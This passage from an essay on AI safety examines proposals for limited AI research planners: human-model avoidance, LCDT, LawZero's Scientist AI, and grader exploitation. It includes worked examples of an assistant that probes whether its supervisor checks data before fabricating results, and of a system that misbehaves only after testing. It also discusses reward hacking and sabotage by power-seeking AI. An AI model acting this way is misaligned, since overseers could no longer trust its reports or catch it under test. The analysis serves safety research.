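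Kumar and Garrabrant accept that human models are hard to avoid. A transit system is for people, so even a description of the task of designing one reveals something about what people want. A puzzle also reveals something about its designer. An AI that knows nothing about people can't fill in what its instructions leave out. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that training in computer-generated worlds would be less likely to produce human models than training on human writing and video. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so a research assistant built on one starts with a lot of information about people.

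A commenter on Arbital's page doubted that anyone would accept such a large loss of ability for safety. The commenter also thought that an AI that became dangerous just by thinking about people would have a deep flaw, which would probably cause trouble in another way. This second point is a good reply to anyone who hopes that an AI's ignorance of people will make up for its bad aims. It has less force against Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about reviewers, since a system can learn to please reviewers without any harmful aim.

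### Problems and problem-solvers

Policy-invariance is a property of a problem, not of the system that solves it. The hidden state in a POMDP can describe people as well as molecules. If it describes people, a solver will plan around them, just as it can plan around an opponent whose policy is fixed.

Suppose a research assistant gets a reward of 1 whenever its supervisor approves a report. If it does an honest analysis, the supervisor approves the report 60% of the time. If it makes up a result instead, the supervisor approves the report unless he checks the raw data. Half of all supervisors always check and half never do, and the assistant doesn't know which kind it has. The expected reward is 0.6 for an honest analysis and 0.5 for a made-up result, so the assistant does the honest analysis.

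Now suppose the assistant can first submit a trivial report with a harmless error in the raw data. The report earns nothing whether or not the error is caught. A supervisor who checks will correct the error. If a correction comes back, the assistant does the honest analysis and expects a reward of 0.6. If none does, it makes up the result and gets 1. Its average reward rises to 0.8.

The solver has found a plan to deceive the supervisor. Its model contains a hidden variable with two possible values and the probability of a correction under each, but no beliefs, incentives or expectations. The supervisor follows a fixed rule, so by the formal test he is part of nature. Removing a module for strategic reasoning wouldn't have prevented the deception, because the solver never used one.

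Limiting what the system knows about people would still help. The assistant needed to know how often supervisors check, and without a record of past supervisors it would have had to predict this another way. But a system that builds its own model from data may pick up any pattern that predicts its reward, including patterns in how people behave.

The deception also depended on the reward. The same solver would have had no reason to make anything up if its reward had been determined by an independent measurement of whether the result was correct. Designers can therefore change what the system thinks its actions can influence, or what training rewards, without changing what it knows about people.

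### Cutting the links to other agents

Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger's *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) changes what the planner assumes it can influence. An ordinary causal planner traces the effects of each possible act through a causal diagram. A planner using LCDT ("lonely" causal decision theory) first cuts the last arrow on every path from its act to another agent's decision. It then assumes that the other agent will respond to a fixed guess about how the planner acts, whatever the planner actually does.

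Shimi and Hubinger apply this to a system that might behave well until its tests are over. In the simplest version, the system faces one test and then one real use, but can't tell which it is in. Misbehaving in the test earns 1 and ends the run, misbehaving in real use earns 4, and never misbehaving earns nothing. A planner that can commit to a single probability does best to misbehave 5/8 of the time, which earns about 1.56 on average, so it often passes the test. An LCDT planner assumes that its behaviour in the test can't affect the overseer, so only real use matters to it. It always misbehaves, and the developers catch it in the test.

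The drawback is that an LCDT planner has no incentive to deal with people at all. Shimi and Hubinger admit that it couldn't even ask someone to open a door. The research assistant in the earlier example would plan as if nothing it wrote could affect the supervisor's approval, so it would have no reason either to fake a result or to do an honest analysis. A commenter on their post notes that the method may work much better if a sensor or software supplies the reward.

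LCDT also relies on someone marking which parts of the diagram are agents. If the diagram represents a person as a collection of mechanisms, none marked as an agent, LCDT has no links to cut. The supervisor appeared in the solver's model only as a hidden variable. If only a third of supervisors checked the data, an LCDT planner with that model would fake the result, because faking would be worth 0.67 and honesty 0.6. Kenton and colleagues' method for finding agents might help, but it can mistake a strategic agent for chance.

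LCDT also doesn't prevent a planner from exploiting what it expects people to do. When a footballer takes a penalty and the goalkeeper must dive at the same moment, neither influences the other's choice, so there is no causal arrow between them to cut. An LCDT footballer will shoot wherever it thinks the goalkeeper is less likely to go.

A more basic difficulty for research is that LCDT also cuts the arrows to the planner's own future decisions. An experiment is usually worth doing because its result affects what the researcher does next, but an LCDT planner would see no value in an experiment whose only purpose was to guide its later choices. It could still choose informative experiments if it were rewarded for information directly, but it would assume that its next question won't depend on the answer to this one. Under LCDT, the chemist with the unlabelled sample couldn't plan to ask about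 B after learning that the sample wasn't A. Shimi and Hubinger think LCDT is mainly useful for imitating other systems, such as an idealised process of human deliberation. This avoids some of these difficulties but leaves the planning to the system being imitated.

### A predictor with no stake in the answer

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI" in 2025, and LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded, is developing it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of having ways to act, pursuing goals and being intelligent. They want to limit the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible. The system's central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true.

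In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want the Predictor to forecast other agents' plans and deceptions, and even the effects of its own answers. They try to ensure that it has no preference among those effects.

The design separates facts from what people say. Measurements, proofs and program outputs enter the training data as facts. Almost everything else enters as a record that someone said it, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. The Predictor therefore learns to explain human writing, including the goals and lies in it, instead of learning to imitate it.

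The other part, consequence-invariance, prohibits any training signal that depends on what happens because of the Predictor's answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then plays badly for Brazil to make the prediction come true. Training that scored predictions against later events could reward this, but training on a fixed set of past data can't, because a prediction can't change the answer it is scored against. Such training is therefore a problem against nature, even when the questions are about people.

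Separate code then decides whether to release each answer, based on the Predictor's estimate of how much more likely release would make certain harms. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the code withholds the answer. The second estimate requires modeling people, which gives Scientist AI an advantage over STEM AI.

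Training might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply such a share. They prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

If at most one in a billion Predictors in every group were dangerous, and training multiplied that proportion by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that the proportion (R) is small because serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that the multiplier (C) is small because training never rewards harm.

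The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions of C and R, so the argument depends on how large C and R are. C is harder to judge. If the ability to plan makes a Predictor more accurate, training will favour that ability, and C will depend on how often a Predictor that can plan also has aims of its own. Bengio and colleagues accept that such aims could arise, but reply that a Predictor could pursue them only through a sustained pattern of errors, which the training objective penalises. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the argument a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them.

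The proof also leaves out much of what a research planner would do, because it doesn't cover larger systems that use the Predictor to act. Nor does it cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. The Predictor could supply the probabilities for calculating each experiment's expected information gain, and separate code could select the experiment with the highest expected gain by a rule that anyone can inspect. But a long project needs planning over many steps, and the proof doesn't show that code for such planning would be safe. The results of these experiments could also enter the next Predictor's training data, so that data would partly depend on the current Predictor's answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that training doesn't reward the current Predictor for influencing its successor's data.

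The project has grown quickly, but LawZero was still building the system in November 2026. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports initial funding of $40 million from philanthropists in June 2025. Canada has since committed C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. Bengio and colleagues have so far given requirements for separating facts from claims in the training data, but no finished method.

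### Do games and science use the same skills?

If playing against opponents and solving scientific problems required separate skills, designers could train a system in one and not the other. Some of the evidence suggests that the two require many of the same skills.

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In *Discovering Faster Matrix Multiplication Algorithms with Reinforcement Learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) adapted it into AlphaTensor, which looks for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). They turned the search into a one-player game. The board is a three-dimensional array of numbers representing the multiplication problem. Each move subtracts a simple array, which corresponds to one multiplication, and the aim is to reduce every number to zero in as few moves as possible.

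AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1. The usual method needs 64, and the best one known before needed 49. AlphaTensor kept AlphaZero's combination of a neural network that suggests moves and a search that looks ahead, but it had no opponent. The researchers trained it on the matrix problem, posed as a game, so the result shows that the same design can learn either Go or mathematics, not that skill at Go helps with mathematics. Choosing a design suited to science therefore won't keep a system from learning to play against people.

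In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025) tested whether skill learned by playing against an opponent transfers to other tasks. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by having it play Kuhn poker against itself. Kuhn poker has three cards and one round of betting, and good players sometimes bluff. The training included no mathematics problems, but the model's scores rose by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning tests. It did better than a copy trained to imitate 25,000 expert games. A model that already reasoned well improved by only 2%.

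Liu and colleagues attribute the transfer to habits such as dividing a problem into cases and calculating expected values. Decisions against nature need these habits too, so the study doesn't show that mathematics benefits from understanding opponents. The training may also have brought out abilities the model already had. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that random rewards raised a different Qwen model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards did little for models from other families. A later version of *SPIRAL* reports improvements in a Llama model as well, so a peculiarity of Qwen is less likely to be the whole explanation.

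Designers of a limited assistant would worry more about transfer the other way, from science to dealing with opponents. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models and found that most that had become good at mathematics hadn't improved much at other tasks. In a controlled comparison, skills transferred better when a model was trained by reinforcement learning than when it imitated worked solutions. But the tests outside mathematics covered subjects such as science and coding, not play against opponents.

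Social reasoning may also be difficult to remove from a trained model. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *How Large Language Models Encode Theory-of-Mind*, altered about 0.001% of a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model became much worse at answering questions about what other people believe, but also at understanding language in general. A more precise method might do less damage. Designers most need an experiment that removes a model's ability to reason strategically about people and then measures how well it plans research, but none seems to have been published.

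### What AI research planners can do

*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models turn an idea into a research plan. The ideas came from 200 papers at a leading machine-learning conference, chosen to exclude any the models might have seen in training. Each plan had to cover earlier work, methods, experiments, resources and ethics. Another model graded it with yes-or-no questions based on the original paper, such as whether the plan included a particular kind of analysis.

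GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini did best, but still had substantial room for improvement. Surprisingly, letting models search for and read papers gave no better results than just asking for a plan. Newer models may do much better, since GPT-5 is now more than a year old. The test begins after someone has chosen the idea, so it doesn't measure how well a model decides what to investigate. The questions are meant to cover what any good plan needs, but they may penalise a plan that is better than the published one.

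By 2026, researchers were building systems that cover more of the process. *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026), from the British research funding agency ARIA, describes systems that generate hypotheses, design experiments and interpret the results in a continuous loop. It treats as an open question whether they can discover new rules or only derive simple consequences of what they have seen. OpenAI's *Science* page lists a November 2026 account of how GPT-6 Astra helped turn an idea in particle physics into a detailed proof. Helping to produce such a proof is substantial scientific work, but it doesn't show that the model chose the problem.

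### A judge in the environment

Developers often train models by grading what they produce. The grader then becomes part of the environment, and the model does best by producing whatever the grader accepts. If the grader is a person, or a model trained to predict human judgements, this violates the four-premise argument's condition that only the experimenter has to be convinced. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such a model to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

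Huang and colleagues checked the grading model they used by grading ten plans themselves. It agreed with them on 91% of the questions, and about 94% of the requirements it marked as met were actually met. That is accurate enough to compare models. Using the grader as a reward in training would be riskier, because a planner could score higher by learning which omissions the grader tends to miss, and the grader's errors would then no longer be random.

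METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in 2026 that some models exploited flaws in how their work was scored. A model can do this without understanding anyone's mind, since the scorer may be a simple program. But the habit of looking for what the scorer will accept could also be useful against a human judge.

AlphaTensor's grader has no such flaws, because it needs only arithmetic to check that the numbers have reached zero. Programs that check mathematical proofs are similar, and a laboratory measurement can be nearly as hard to manipulate. Developers who want a planner for decisions against nature can therefore train it mainly on problems with graders like these.

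Carlsmith, in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* (2025), argues for a similar division within alignment research. He is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof. He thinks much of the experimental work resembles normal science, which people have a good record of judging. Conceptual work is harder, because often people can evaluate it only by thinking about it, and they already disagree about which existing work is good.

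### How much planning does alignment research need?

When OpenAI set out a plan in 2022 to use AI for alignment research, a critic objected that doing this research well requires strong consequentialist reasoning, or choosing actions by working out their effects. A tool can assist with the research without such reasoning, as Google Docs does. But the critic added that a tool that makes researchers 20% more productive isn't a plan for solving the problem.

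A defender of the plan asked how much of this reasoning would be needed for 95% or 99% of the work. His example was a theorem prover trained like AlphaZero. It plans many steps ahead within a proof, but nothing that happens after the proof affects its reward. Such a system can plan very well without having any reason to influence its supervisors next week.

The theorem prover is a good model for research that divides into short tasks with clear results. It is less useful for deciding what to work on for the next five years. A new instrument may prove useful only through experiments nobody has thought of yet, so a planner must value distant effects to see a reason to build it. Over five years, those effects also depend on funders, colleagues and supervisors. The critic also worried that developers might not notice when an assistant began to plan this way, because they would see only that its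 work was improving.

Carlsmith defends the more ambitious aim of building AI systems that match the best human experts at alignment research. He argues that this can't be harder than building a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. If people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, he reasons, they could also build the AI researchers and get much more work done. He expects any AI able to escape human control to be capable of this research too. The difficulty would be getting it to do the research honestly, since an AI secretly seeking power could sabotage its work or hold back its best ideas.

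Even a perfectly honest system would need to understand other minds for some of this work. Designing a test that an AI model can't recognise requires predicting what the model will notice and how it will respond. A behaviorist genie or a STEM AI couldn't do this, and an LCDT planner would assume that its choice of test made no difference to the model's decisions. Of these proposals, only Scientist AI would attempt the prediction, because it restricts what training rewards, not what the system can understand. But if its Predictor can forecast which tests will fool a model, it can probably also forecast which answers will fool a supervisor, so its safety depends on whether training leaves it with no reason to give those answers.
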